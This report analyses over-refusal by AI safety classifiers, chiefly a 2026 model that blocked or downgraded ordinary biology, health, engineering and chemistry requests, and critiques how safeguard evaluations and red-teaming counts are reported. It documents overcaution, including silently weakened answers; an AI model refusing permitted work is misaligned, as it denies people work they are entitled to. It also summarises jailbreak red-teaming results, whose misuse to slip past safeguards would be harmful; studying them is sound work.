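When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, many testers could not get it to answer all their questions. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged requests went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. API customers got a refusal unless they had switched the fallback on. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models on a range of tasks, published fallback rates on release day. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected results from other testers. Two studies looked at medicine in more detail. *Capabilities of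 Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) used standard medical benchmarks, and *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) used questions that people type into search engines.

| Test | Refused or sent to a weaker model | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests | about 8% | Artificial Analysis |
| Humanity's Last Exam, difficult academic questions | 9% | Artificial Analysis |
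| Agents' Last Exam, long tasks for AI agents | about 35% | *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* |
| Consumer health questions | 48.6% | Adiniaev and colleagues |
| Biomedical benchmarks | 8.0% to 99.4%, depending on the benchmark | *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* |
| ProgramBench, a programming test | 100% | *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* |

Anthropic's own figure was fewer than 5% of sessions. This is consistent with the table, because benchmarks contain many more science questions than ordinary sessions do. Anthropic also reported very low over-refusal on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias, which is consistent too, since those prompts don't test the subjects the classifiers were blocking. Anthropic later confirmed that it had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

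Some of the questions blocked in the health study were ordinary. Adiniaev and colleagues found that Fable 5 sent 243 of 500 questions (48.6%) to the weaker model, including 90% of those containing the word "cancer" and 95% of those containing "survive". Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, answered 218 of the 243. The 48.6% rate may not hold for health questions in general, because the sample was the first 500 questions in alphabetical order, which groups questions by their opening word and so over-represents some ways of asking.

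Much of this did not show up in average scores. When the testing company Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, Fable 5's overall score fell from 75.14% to 74.92%, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. But its score on the hardest set of GPQA science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, moving it from second place to 94th. A chemistry department would probably choose another model because of these refusals, though a company choosing one for office work could ignore them.

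Legitimate requests were also refused outside biology and chemistry. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the September version needed a fallback model on 195 of 262 tasks in SRE Bench, which tests site reliability engineering (keeping online services running). The scores imply that the system solved about 42% of the tasks that Fable 5.1 handled alone but only 16% of those that involved a fallback. The weaker fallback model may not explain the whole gap, because the blocked tasks may also have been harder. Mercor, which tests models on professional work, found that losses were similarly concentrated after Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and re-released it with stricter safeguards. The model's score for diagnosing faults from monitoring data fell by 19 points, while its score for connecting software systems fell by only 2.

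Even within biology, refusals affected some specialists much more than others. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, analysed 10,552 runs of Fable 5.1 on its benchmarks in September 2026. The model almost always refused work on pathogens, and it often refused to interpret human genomes, for instance when asked how a genetic variant affects a patient's response to a drug. It never refused tasks on zebrafish, mice and other model organisms. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's safeguards caused fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

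In extreme cases, a safeguard can make a model useless to one person. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'* (2026) describes a disease modeller whom Fable 5 downgraded in essentially every session, even when the message was just "hello". The word is harmless, so the classifier was probably reacting to something else in the session.

### Losses that a refusal count misses

Refusal counts miss answers that a safeguard changes without refusing. In the Gandalf experiment, for example, the long instruction shortened GPT-4's answers. At launch, Fable 5 had a safeguard against competitors' AI research that could weaken answers without notifying the user. According to The Register, Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

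Refusals can also interrupt agents partway through a task. On LatchBio's benchmarks outside biosecurity, most refusals came after Fable 5.1 had started its analysis. It had typically run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens by then. In a refusal count, such an interruption counts the same as a declined one-line question, although the user has lost more time and may have to start again.

The software that runs an agent can affect whether a request is refused as much as the request itself. On one of LatchBio's benchmarks, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of tasks in a program called Pi and 16.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code. The earlier model Opus 5 had refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi on most benchmarks. A refusal rate therefore applies to a combination of model and software, and a customer who uses a different program may see a very different rate.

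Customers may also have to pay for work that the model abandons. According to the documentation for a testing tool from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Anthropic bills for attempts that the model declines partway through. If the model declines before producing any output, Anthropic bills only in some categories, including biology.

People who give up asking are the hardest loss to measure, because their leaving lowers the refusal rate. Suppose virologists send 100 of a service's 10,000 weekly requests, and the safeguard refuses 50 of those and no others, a rate of 0.5%. If all the virologists leave, a sample of the remaining traffic would show a rate of zero, even though the safeguard hasn't improved. To detect this, a developer would have to track whether refused users come back and whether they still ask about the same subjects.

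### Deciding which requests deserved an answer

A refusal is wrongful only if the request deserved an answer. To decide which requests did, XSTest relied on its researchers' judgement, OR-Bench on other language models, and Campbell and colleagues on the competition setting. All three methods can produce errors. One competition prompt asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, to train competitors. The purpose was legitimate, but a developer could reasonably forbid the request because the program would work just as well on a stranger's network.

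The chemistry sample that Sharma and colleagues took from WildChat has a similar weakness. They call the conversations benign, but selected them by asking a model only whether each one was about chemistry, so some of the 3.4% that the classifiers blocked may have been real attempts to get dangerous information.

Annotators can disagree even about whether a system refused. The three researchers who checked responses for Campbell and colleagues had an agreement score (Fleiss' kappa) of 0.80, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two reviewers in the health study only had to record whether each question had gone to the weaker model, but they disagreed on 26 of 500. Judging whether a request deserved an answer is harder, because it depends on the developer's policy and on who is likely to ask.

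*RefusalBench* reduces disagreement among reviewers by making its 15 forbidden prompts clear-cut. Each one has an explicitly harmful goal, asks for something the user could act on, mentions no medical or defensive purpose, and is specific enough for reviewers to agree on. This makes the labels more reliable but tests only easy cases. Changing a threshold mostly affects requests with middling scores, which are often the ones reviewers disagree about.

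Mistakes in the labels matter more as refusal rates fall. If 2% of the prompts in a supposedly harmless test set deserved a refusal, a model that made every decision correctly would appear to over-refuse 2% of the time. A model that answered everything would get a perfect score, and a developer that tuned its safeguard to this test would increase leakage. Benchmark authors could reduce this risk by publishing every annotator's label instead of only the majority label. Developers could then calculate one refusal rate for prompts that all annotators considered harmless and another for the disputed ones.

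## What published safeguard evaluations report and omit

Most recent safeguard evaluations measure wrongful refusals, but often as an average over requests that are easy to recognise as harmless. This hides much of the burden on people whose legitimate work resembles an attack. In *SoK*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) surveyed defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety measures. They found that evaluations concentrated on blocking known attacks and frequently ignored false positives and computing overhead.

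Reporting varies across eight evaluations. Three describe developers' own classifiers: the two Anthropic papers, by Sharma and colleagues and by Cunningham and colleagues, and the Gemini paper by Kramár and colleagues. Jawad and Brunel tested their own defence for hidden prompts. The other four compare many systems. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests 11 defences on six open models. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kuamr, Birur and colleagues, 2025) compares commercial and open safeguards, including one sold by the researchers' employer, Enkrypt AI. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) uses the BELLS benchmark, and *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tests 33 systems on the successor to BELLS.

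| Evaluation | Curve or single point | Benign data | Equal false positive rates | Attackers adapt | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | One pair of thresholds | Claude.ai, WildChat, OR-Bench, chemistry sets | Thresholds set within limits | Yes, paid testers | Headline rate rests on 19 conversations |
| Cunningham and colleagues | One point per system | WildChat, real traffic | Mostly, at 0.1% of WildChat | Yes, paid testers | No intervals |
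| Kramár and colleagues | One point per probe, another with different weights | Google traffic, with borderline requests separate | No | Partly | Intervals for overall error only |
| Zhang and colleagues | One point per defence | Real user questions, XSTest | No | No | No intervals |
| Kuamr and colleagues | One F1 score per dataset | Ordinary and borderline sets | No | No | No intervals |
| Mariaccia and colleagues | One point and a combined score | About 330 plainly harmless prompts | No | No | ± ranges |
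| Waibl and colleagues | One point per system | 300 plainly harmless prompts, plus harmless requests in jailbreak wording | No | No | 95% intervals |
| Jawad and Brunel | One result per defence | Ordinary questions for each product | Answer similarity instead | No | Randomness switched off |

### One point per system

Reporting one catch rate and one false-alarm rate per system doesn't show whether one safeguard is better than another or just stricter. Waibl and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, used as a classifier, caught 90.5% of jailbreak attempts and wrongly flagged 15.9% of harmless prompts, while GPT-5.4 caught 86.4% and wrongly flagged 12.5%. They conclude that newer or larger models mostly raise fewer false alarms without catching more attacks. But GPT-5.4 may just flag fewer prompts of both kinds, without being any better at telling them apart. The evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved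 on Sonnet 4.5 is clearer, because it caught slightly more attacks (77.7% against 76.6%) and wrongly flagged far fewer harmless prompts (14.4% against 25.6%).

Kramár and colleagues came closest to plotting a curve of one error rate against the other. They tried nine wordings of the instructions for their language-model classifiers and plotted both error rates for each. Changing the wording mostly lowered one rate while raising the other, and no wording beat the original on both.

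Kumar and colleagues argue that any attempt to reduce leakage must make a system either less useful or slower. This is true when a developer moves the threshold on one classifier, but not necessarily when the developer builds a better classifier, as Anthropic appears to have done. Kumar and colleagues have only one score per dataset, so they cannot distinguish these two cases.

Matching false positive rates helps compare classifiers, but only on the data used for matching. Cunningham and colleagues set both their version of the older design and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. In production, the older design refused nearly twice the share of requests that the exchange classifier did, perhaps partly because the two systems guarded different models with different traffic.

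### How presentation changes the conclusion

An evaluation that reports attack success but not refusals of safe questions can make a nearly unusable system look excellent. Zhang and colleagues tested a defence called Self-Defend, in which the model examines a request before answering it. On Mistral-7B, it cut the share of unsafe questions answered from 28% to 1%, but raised the share of safe questions refused in XSTest from 0.4% to 81%.

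A safeguard's apparent effect on usability also depends on how usability is measured. Zhang and colleagues recommend the perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, and call it often the safest default for general-purpose assistants. They note that it barely changed scores on mathematics, law and health tests. But with the filter, the six models fully refused 43% to 45% of ordinary questions from real users, compared with 1.6% to 2.8% without it. The filter reduced the share of unsafe questions answered by at most 3.5 percentage points, but the study tested only plainly worded questions, and perplexity filters are designed to catch attacks that contain unreadable strings of text.

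The partial refusal rates in these results are harder to interpret. For one model and defence, the published rates of full and partial refusal add up to 111%, so the partial rate must sometimes include full refusals.

Kumar and colleagues report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of cases caught. Several of their datasets appear to contain only harmless prompts. On such a dataset, a score of F means that the safeguard passed F/(2 − F) of the prompts, so a score of 0.8 means that it blocked a third of them.

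| Safeguard | Dataset | F1 | Implied share wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Everyday chatbot prompts | 0.112 | 94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, simple instruction | Borderline prompts | 0.873 | 23% |
| Enkrypt AI | Borderline prompts | 0.920 | 15% |
| Microsoft Azure | Borderline prompts | 1.000 | 0% |

Kumar and colleagues write that their company's product strikes a favourable balance, although it apparently flagged about one in seven harmless borderline prompts. Azure's perfect score is also a poor guide to overall quality, because it scored 0.010 on one set of attacks, which suggests that it flagged almost nothing in either set.

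A combined score can hide failures in both directions. The BELLS score gives a quarter of the weight to detecting plainly worded harmful requests, a quarter to detecting disguised ones and half to avoiding false positives. A program that flagged nothing would score 0.5, and so would one that flagged everything. LLM Guard, an open-source product, caught fewer than 1% of the plainly worded harmful requests and still scored 0.700. (The main results table in Mariaccia and colleagues appears to have its two detection headings reversed, but their breakdown by type of harm makes the low figure clear.)

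The score leaves out borderline requests and harmless requests in jailbreak wording. An accompanying post, also called *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, explains that such requests are ambiguous and would add noise. It also says that specialised products flag anything written in a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. The ranking therefore does not reflect this known weakness.

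Waibl and colleagues separately tested harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks. Lakera Guard, a commercial product, caught 95.3% of jailbreak attempts, the highest rate in the comparison, but wrongly flagged 81.9% of these harmless requests. Few people phrase harmless requests this way, so most users would be refused far less often. The result mainly shows that the product reacts more to a request's style than to its content. Partly for this reason, Waibl and colleagues report detection, false positives, delay and cost separately.

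Pooling different kinds of harmless requests can also change which system seems best. Among the 16 classifiers that Kramár and colleagues compared, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest weighted error, but it wrongly flagged 14% of short borderline requests, about twice the rate of Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks less weight, Flash fell from first to eighth, even though its decisions were the same. A standard type of probe rose from ninth to third, although at its new threshold it missed 92% of attacks hidden in very long prompts.

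The area under the ROC curve did not indicate that failure. The same type of probe had one of the highest median areas, about 0.98, when Kramár and colleagues tested it on academic datasets. Those datasets contained much shorter texts, so a high score on them was a poor predictor of performance on long prompts.

In the BELLS-O test of ordinary requests, two of the best systems had false positive rates of 0.3% and 1.7%. These rates would be hard to tell apart on a linear axis, but out of a million legitimate requests, the systems would wrongly flag about 3,000 and 17,000.

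### Detection at very low false positive rates

Carlini and colleagues proposed reporting how many training records an attack identifies at very low false positive rates, plotted on logarithmic axes, rather than the area under the curve. An attack that exposes a few people with near certainty is a serious breach of privacy, even if it does no better than guessing for everyone else.

The same method suits safeguards, because a developer can usually tolerate only a very low false positive rate. Reporting detection at false positive rates of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% would let readers compare systems at rates they might use.

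Many test sets are too small to measure low false positive rates precisely. If a safeguard flags none of n harmless prompts, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, using a 95% upper confidence limit. Qwen3Guard, the top system for ordinary requests in BELLS-O, flagged none of 300 harmless prompts. Its true rate on similar prompts could be as high as about 1%, or 10,000 wrongful flags per million harmless requests. Waibl and colleagues repeated this test five times, which measures variation between runs but adds no new prompts. Mariaccia and colleagues report LLM Guard's false positive rate as 0.0% ± 0.0%, but about 330 prompts are too few to establish the rate that precisely.

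Kramár and colleagues had 33,132 ordinary test prompts, enough to measure a false positive rate of 0.1% reasonably well. Their borderline sets were much smaller, so the measurement is least precise for the users most likely to be refused. Nearly all the published rates fit samples of 149 short requests and 61 longer conversations. If those were the sample sizes, their chosen probe's 6.7% false positive rate on short borderline requests represents 10 prompts, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 12%, and the probe flagged three prompts at the more permissive setting.

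### What the red-teaming counts support

Cunningham and colleagues compared the security of their systems by red-teaming, in which people try to break a system on the developer's behalf. As before, a serious vulnerability is a method that works on more than five of the eight forbidden questions. The intervals below assume that discoveries occur independently and at a constant average rate, and so follow a Poisson distribution.

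| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older two-classifier design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

Testers found 73% fewer vulnerabilities per query in the production system than in the older design, but the intervals for the two rates overlap widely. That overlap doesn't prove that the systems are equally secure. At the older design's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities in the 198,000 queries to the production system, and they found one. If the two systems were equally secure, a result at least this favourable to the production system would occur about 15% of the time.

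Testers found no method that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions from the production system. This is weak evidence that it improved on the older design. Testers found four such methods against the older design, and at that rate they would expect to find only 1.1 in 198,000 queries. Even with no improvement, there would be about a 32% chance of finding none.

Anthropic also changed the rules before testing the two-stage cascade and the production system. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with grading rubrics, and stopped counting their queries against a limited allowance. It raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and paid less for methods that answered fewer questions. The extra guidance should have made vulnerabilities easier to find. But testers may have sent more queries once these were no longer counted, which would lower the rate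 per query, and the new rewards gave them less reason to report a method that answered only six questions. Together, the changes could have raised or lowered the rate.

The last two systems faced the same revised rules, but their results give little evidence about which is more secure. If they were equally secure, a result at least as favourable to the production system would occur about half the time.

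Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from users whose refusal rate was above 5%, to exclude people who were using the programme for other purposes. This cutoff could also exclude a skilled attacker who rarely triggered the classifier, and it would exclude more people if the classifier were more permissive.

The counts better support the broader claim that systems are harder to break when they judge an answer together with the request that produced it, as all three newer systems do. Together, the newer systems had 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. If all the systems were equally secure, a split at least this favourable to the newer ones would occur about 4% or 5% of the time. This is moderate evidence, although combining the rounds ignores changes in the rules, questions and guarded models.

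The test on stored attacks, which compared classifiers at equal refusal rates, has a smaller flaw. Cunningham and colleagues used the test attacks to choose how to combine the probe's score with the separate classifier's, which inflates the result, but a simple average did almost as well. Neither kind of test shows how much more secure the production system is than the older design.

### Would publishing a curve help attackers?

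Developers have good reasons to keep some evaluation material private. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* explains that the researchers withheld most of the BELLS prompts to prevent misuse and stop developers from tuning their products to the test. The instructions that Kramár and colleagues optimised for attacking their monitor could directly help an attacker, and the team did not release them.

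A ROC curve is much less useful to an attacker. It shows what share of the test attacks get through at each false positive rate, but not the attacks themselves. The threshold is also of little use to someone who can't see the scores. An attacker can already learn whether a request succeeds by sending it.

In work published by Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues disclose how much traffic the production system escalates, the probe's weight in the final score (55%) and two general ways of getting around the older system. These details seem at least as sensitive as a curve for the whole collection of attacks, so it is hard to argue that publishing the curve would be too dangerous.

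Publishing results for each type of attack is riskier, because attackers can use them to find the weakest point. Waibl and colleagues publish such a breakdown for the systems they tested, including one disguise that the median system detected only 12% of the time. Customers also benefit from knowing about that weakness. A developer could publish the overall curve and give the detailed one to outside evaluators under an agreement. It could also restrict access to the test prompts, as Waibl and colleagues did by requiring people to request their datasets.

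None of this justifies withholding false positive rates for legitimate users. A breakdown by profession would help a hospital or security team decide whether the product was usable. It might reveal which subjects the safeguard monitors most closely, but users can discover that by asking ordinary questions.

### The usability losses that remain hidden

Current evaluations hide usability losses, especially those concentrated in particular fields. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it reported a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions. Unlike a refusal rate for biology, that figure did not show biologists that the model was blocking almost all of their queries.

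Even a separate test of borderline requests can miss losses in a specialised field. Zhang and colleagues used Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, to check the answers of a Llama 3.1 model. With the classifier, the model fully refused only 2.8% of ordinary user questions, but its accuracy fell from 53% to 15% on health questions and from 31% to 9% on law questions. Its mathematics score hardly changed, so a developer who tested only general questions and mathematics would have missed these losses. The results don't show how much of the drop came from blocked answers.

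Averages of answer quality can also hide refusals. While tuning their defence, Jawad and Brunel required protected answers to be, on average, at least 90% as similar to reference answers as unprotected answers were. A defence could meet that requirement if every answer became slightly worse, or if one question in ten got a useless reply and the rest were unaffected. The second case would be much worse for anyone who kept asking the kind of question that failed. Reporting the share of very poor answers alongside the average would distinguish the two cases.

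Published evaluations also cover long tasks poorly. Waibl and colleagues exclude multi-turn conversations, AI agents and real traffic from their benchmark. Kramár and colleagues include longer conversations, but the borderline ones are synthetic. Neither evaluation measures how often legitimate users have to abandon a project after a refusal halfway through.

Official guidance can leave the same gap when evaluators use it mainly as a list of dangers. Waibl and colleagues matched their harm categories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose systemic risks include weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers can use the benchmark to show that their safeguards cover those risks. But coverage doesn't measure the burden on legitimate users, since a safeguard that refused every chemistry question would cover chemical weapons completely. Waibl and colleagues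 had to measure false positives, delay and cost separately. An official test that measured only coverage would reward developers for refusing too much.

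## The compliance budget and other findings on security that burdens users

A refusal count weights all refusals equally, but research on workplace security suggests that a person's tenth refusal of the day may do more harm than their first of the month. Although most of this research concerns passwords and browser warnings, not AI, it examines the same problem of controls that interrupt legitimate work.

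### The compliance budget

In *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham asked 17 employees of two large companies why they did or didn't follow security rules. The employees' decisions depended mainly on the actual and expected drawbacks and benefits to themselves, and on what they thought the company would gain or lose. These can conflict, as when someone who encrypts a file has to put up with the delay while most of the benefit goes to the company.

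Sasse's slides on the study, *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, list physical and mental effort as burdens in addition to lost time. They also list three ways a control can interfere with a task, which are delaying it, making it fail and forcing the person to start again. Employees respond to these burdens as they perceive them, so a control that takes ten seconds can still seem like a heavy burden if it always interrupts at a bad moment.

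The burden people perceive also adds up across tasks. A new password rule might take a minute a week, but it affects people who may already spend half an hour a day logging in, which is one of Sasse's examples. The compliance budget is the limited effort people will put into all these demands together. According to Beautement and colleagues, people comply up to a threshold, after which their compliance declines. A reasonable rule can therefore fail because earlier rules have used up the budget, so a company should use the budget for the controls that matter most. Pelican Crossing's *Human factors* (2009), a commentary on the idea, adds that the same burden affects people differently and that its effect varies over time.

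Seventeen interviews are enough to discover many of the reasons people break rules. If one employee in ten has a particular reason and would mention it, there is an 83% chance of hearing it from at least one of 17 randomly chosen employees. But 17 interviews are too few to show how common a reason is. If nine of the 17 mentioned it, the share of all employees who would mention it could be anywhere from about 30% to 75%.

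The evidence for a threshold is weaker than the evidence that these burdens matter. To find a threshold, researchers would have to increase the demands on the same people and check whether their compliance held steady and then dropped. Interviews can't distinguish such a drop from a gradual decline, and they rely on people's accounts of their own behaviour. *Comply or die is dead*, a later analysis of interviews with 126 employees, again identified a perceived conflict between security and productive work, which strengthens the evidence that the conflict is real but not that there is a threshold.

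The word "budget" may also suggest that people calculate more carefully than they do. *By revisiting security training through economics principles*, a Bentham's Gaze post about research at University College London, argues that busy employees lack the time and knowledge to find the best option, so they use rules of thumb and settle for one that seems good enough. The post suggests recording employees' "security diet", meaning where their time for security goes. With these records, a company could measure the budget in time spent.

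### Password rules and shadow security

Burdensome controls can also weaken security directly. For *Users Are Not the Enemy*, Adams and Sasse (1999) collected 139 questionnaires, about half of them from one technology company, and interviewed 30 people at that company and a construction firm. People who had many passwords, or had to change them often, chose simpler ones and wrote them down. Half of the respondents said they wrote passwords down. The true share may be higher, because the other half left the question blank instead of answering no.

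One rule that doesn't fit how people work could also turn them against other rules, even ones that take very little effort to follow. A compliance budget that gradually runs out doesn't account for this effect. The technology company required individual passwords even for work that teams did together. Employees considered this incompatible with their work, and Adams and Sasse warn that people in this position may share their passwords and come to see all password rules as pointless.

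Most people in the study still cared about security when they saw a need for it. At the construction firm, where threats were obvious, employees took excellent care of their own passwords.

Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from “Shadow Security”*, found the same mixture of concern and rule-breaking in 118 interviews at a multinational company. All 118 employees understood that they handled important information, and 108 said they took steps to protect it. But many also used workarounds, avoiding security controls to get their work done. Kirlappos and colleagues use the term "shadow security" for the informal practices of employees who care about security but think they can't follow the official policy and do their jobs.

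| Problem | Employees who reported it | Example of a workaround |
|---|---|---|
| A control blocked their main task | 53 | Asking for a document in a form that the filter would accept |
| A control slowed their main task | 47 | Using an unencrypted memory stick, then deleting the files |
| IT support was too slow | 38 | Using a colleague's account |
| They had too many passwords | 37 | Writing them down and protecting the paper |
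| Systems didn't adapt to changed circumstances | 28 | Letting a colleague read their email during a long absence |

Forty-three employees responded to blocked tasks with practices the policy did not prescribe. One new team member had to use other people's logins for about four months and received his own access when he was about to leave.

These counts are not reliable estimates of how common each workaround was. The employees volunteered after reading a company newsletter, so they may have been unusually interested in security. The interviewers also asked about their experience with policies in general and did not press them about rule-breaking, so some may have used a workaround without mentioning it.

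Shadow security protects a company only as well as its employees understand the risks. The person who deleted files from an unencrypted memory stick thought this made the data reasonably safe, a belief that Kirlappos and colleagues describe as a false sense of security. Workarounds also make attacks harder to detect, because a security team that sees one employee's account used by another can't easily tell an intruder from someone trying to finish a report.

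A company could block the workarounds too, but Kirlappos and colleagues expect this to cause resentment and more resistance. Sasse writes that, over time, burdensome security may lead employees to stop answering email from home, decline a company laptop, avoid working with outsiders or quit. None of these breaks a security rule, so a company that counts only violations would miss them. An absence of complaints doesn't show that a control works either, since eight of the employees in the shadow security study said the company ignored the concerns they raised.

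### When advice costs more than the harm

People may also reject a precaution because it isn't worth their time. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, examined the advice to read web addresses carefully in order to spot phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. He used an estimate that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year and assumed that each victim spent 10 hours dealing with the consequences. The average user therefore lost

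0.0037 × 10 × 60 = 2.22 minutes a year

Checking addresses for one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as long as the average user loses to phishing. Even if the checks prevented all phishing, they would take far more time than they saved.

Herley also expressed this in money. He assumed 180 million online adults in the United States and valued their time at $14.50 an hour, twice the minimum wage, so an hour from each is worth $2.6 billion. A minute a day from each costs $15.9 billion a year, while the time victims spend cleaning up is worth $96 million. Including the stolen money would hardly change the comparison, because Herley put it at $60 million a year, or 33 cents per user, and banks usually reimbursed it.

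On these figures, advice that eliminated phishing would be worth following only if it took less than 0.36 seconds a day. (Herley gives this limit for advice that halves the risk, but the limit for that should be 0.18 seconds.) Herley thinks experts overestimate the value of such advice because they consider the worst case, while users care about the average. With a victim rate of 0.37%, the worst case is 270 times as bad as the average.

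The calculation has limits. The 0.37% rate reflects whatever precautions people were already taking, so it can show that an extra check isn't worthwhile, but not that people could safely drop the old ones. Herley also treats 10 hours lost by one person as equal to a minute lost by each of 600 people. If long disruptions do disproportionate harm, the factor of 164 understates the harm of phishing relative to the burden of the checks. Phishing also mostly harms the person who failed to check, whereas a leak of dangerous knowledge could harm many people who had no part in it. An AI developer can add up small burdens over everyone who bears them, as Herley does, but may get a different result.

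Herley agrees with Beautement and colleagues that pieces of advice compete for people's limited effort. Once people have no effort left, they can follow a new rule only by dropping an old one, so he recommends that experts set priorities and retire outdated advice. A decade later, Redmiles (2019), in *Quality and Inequity in Digital Security Education*, found that experts still couldn't or wouldn't narrow down which behaviours mattered most, and users faced hundreds of recommendations.

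Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities*, tested whether people weigh the burden of security against the risks. They gave 150 online workers simulated bank accounts that paid out up to $5 in real money. Each participant was told there was a 1%, 20% or 50% risk that a program would "hack" the account and take everything. Participants could reduce this risk by half or by 90% if they turned on two-factor authentication, which required entering a code from a text message at every login. For someone with $5 in the account, this saved an average of 2.5 cents per hacking attempt at the lowest levels of risk and protection, and $2.25 at the highest.

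Slightly more than half of the participants chose the option that left them better off after counting the value of their time, which is about what random choice between two options would produce. But people chose better when more was at stake, and at medium risk the share who chose correctly rose from 58% in the first round to 69% in the second. Their previous behaviour explained about 35% of the variation in their choices, and their knowledge of how much time the control took explained about 15%. So people respond to risk and to the time a control takes, as Herley argued, but they also tend to repeat their first decision. The experiment involved only one control, so it did not test whether the demands of several controls add up.

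Redmiles and colleagues then used their data to estimate the effect of two-factor authentication on a whole population. Making everyone use it could cause a net loss, but there could be a gain if only people with high risks or low costs used it.

### What people do with repeated warnings

In *Tuning out security warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) found that people became much less likely to heed permission warnings over three weeks. This is habituation, a weakening response to something encountered repeatedly. The decline was much slower when the warnings kept changing their appearance. *The Fog of Warnings* describes how habituation to ordinary notifications can carry over to security warnings, even if people can consciously tell the two apart. People may therefore ignore a security team's warnings because of other notifications, even if the team limits how many it sends.

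However, people do not ignore all warnings. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how Chrome and Firefox users responded to more than 25 million browser warnings. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through to reach the site. A certificate warning means the browser can't verify a site's identity.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
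| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate problem | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In five of the six cases, users heeded most warnings. The data came from people who had agreed to share it, and Akhawe and Felt suspect that such people are more likely than others to click through. In earlier laboratory studies of similar Firefox certificate warnings, 55% to 80% of participants clicked through. In one of those studies, 46% of participants said they continued because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task, so the laboratory results probably overstated how often people ignore warnings in everyday life.

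The accuracy of the warnings probably explains part of the pattern. The warnings about malicious software and phishing came from a list with very few false positives, while certificate warnings often resulted from a badly configured server rather than an attack. People who had seen many false certificate warnings had good reason to take the next one less seriously. Clicking through a warning is therefore not always a mistake, and Akhawe and Felt could not tell which certificate warnings were false.

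Design mattered too, since users clicked through certificate warnings about twice as often in Chrome as in Firefox. Part of this gap comes from counting, because Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a site, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Someone who turned back from one faulty site and visited a second one nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome users may also have paid less attention to the warnings because they saw them repeatedly.

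Chrome users clicked through 81.8% of warnings for the most common certificate error, and they clicked through about half of the warnings within 1.7 seconds. For expired certificates, a less common error, they clicked through 57.4% of warnings and took 2.7 seconds to click through half. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue. But different errors occur on different sites, and they did not follow individuals over time, so this is weaker evidence of habituation than the three-week experiment.

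The effort needed to dismiss a warning seemed to make little difference to how often people dismissed it. Chrome required two clicks to get past a malware warning and Firefox only one, yet Chrome users got past it more often. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once, and an extra click rarely stops them after that.

Users can't click past a refusal as they can these warnings. People can learn to dismiss a familiar warning in a second or two, which makes each one less of a burden but also defeats its purpose. Someone whose work a refusal has stopped is more like the employees whose documents a filter had blocked, who had to find another way or go without.

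### Why repeated refusals may cost more

If each further refusal costs a person more than the last, the harm depends on how refusals are distributed as well as how many there are. Suppose that a person's first refusal in a month costs c, and that each later one costs r × c more than the one before it. The total cost of n refusals to that person is then

cost = c × [n + r × n(n − 1) / 2]

If r is 1, a person's second refusal is twice as burdensome as the first, and the third is three times as burdensome. When 100 people get one refusal each, the total burden is 100c, where c is the burden of a first refusal. If the same 100 refusals are split evenly among five people, each person bears 210c and the total is 1,050c. The table compares this with milder assumptions, including one in which refusals become more burdensome only after a threshold, as the compliance budget suggests.

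| Cost of each further refusal to the same person | 100 people, 1 each | 20 people, 5 each | 5 people, 20 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always c | 100c | 100c | 100c |
| Rises by 0.1c each time | 100c | 120c | 195c |
| Rises by c each time | 100c | 300c | 1,050c |
| c for the first five, then 5c | 100c | 100c | 400c |

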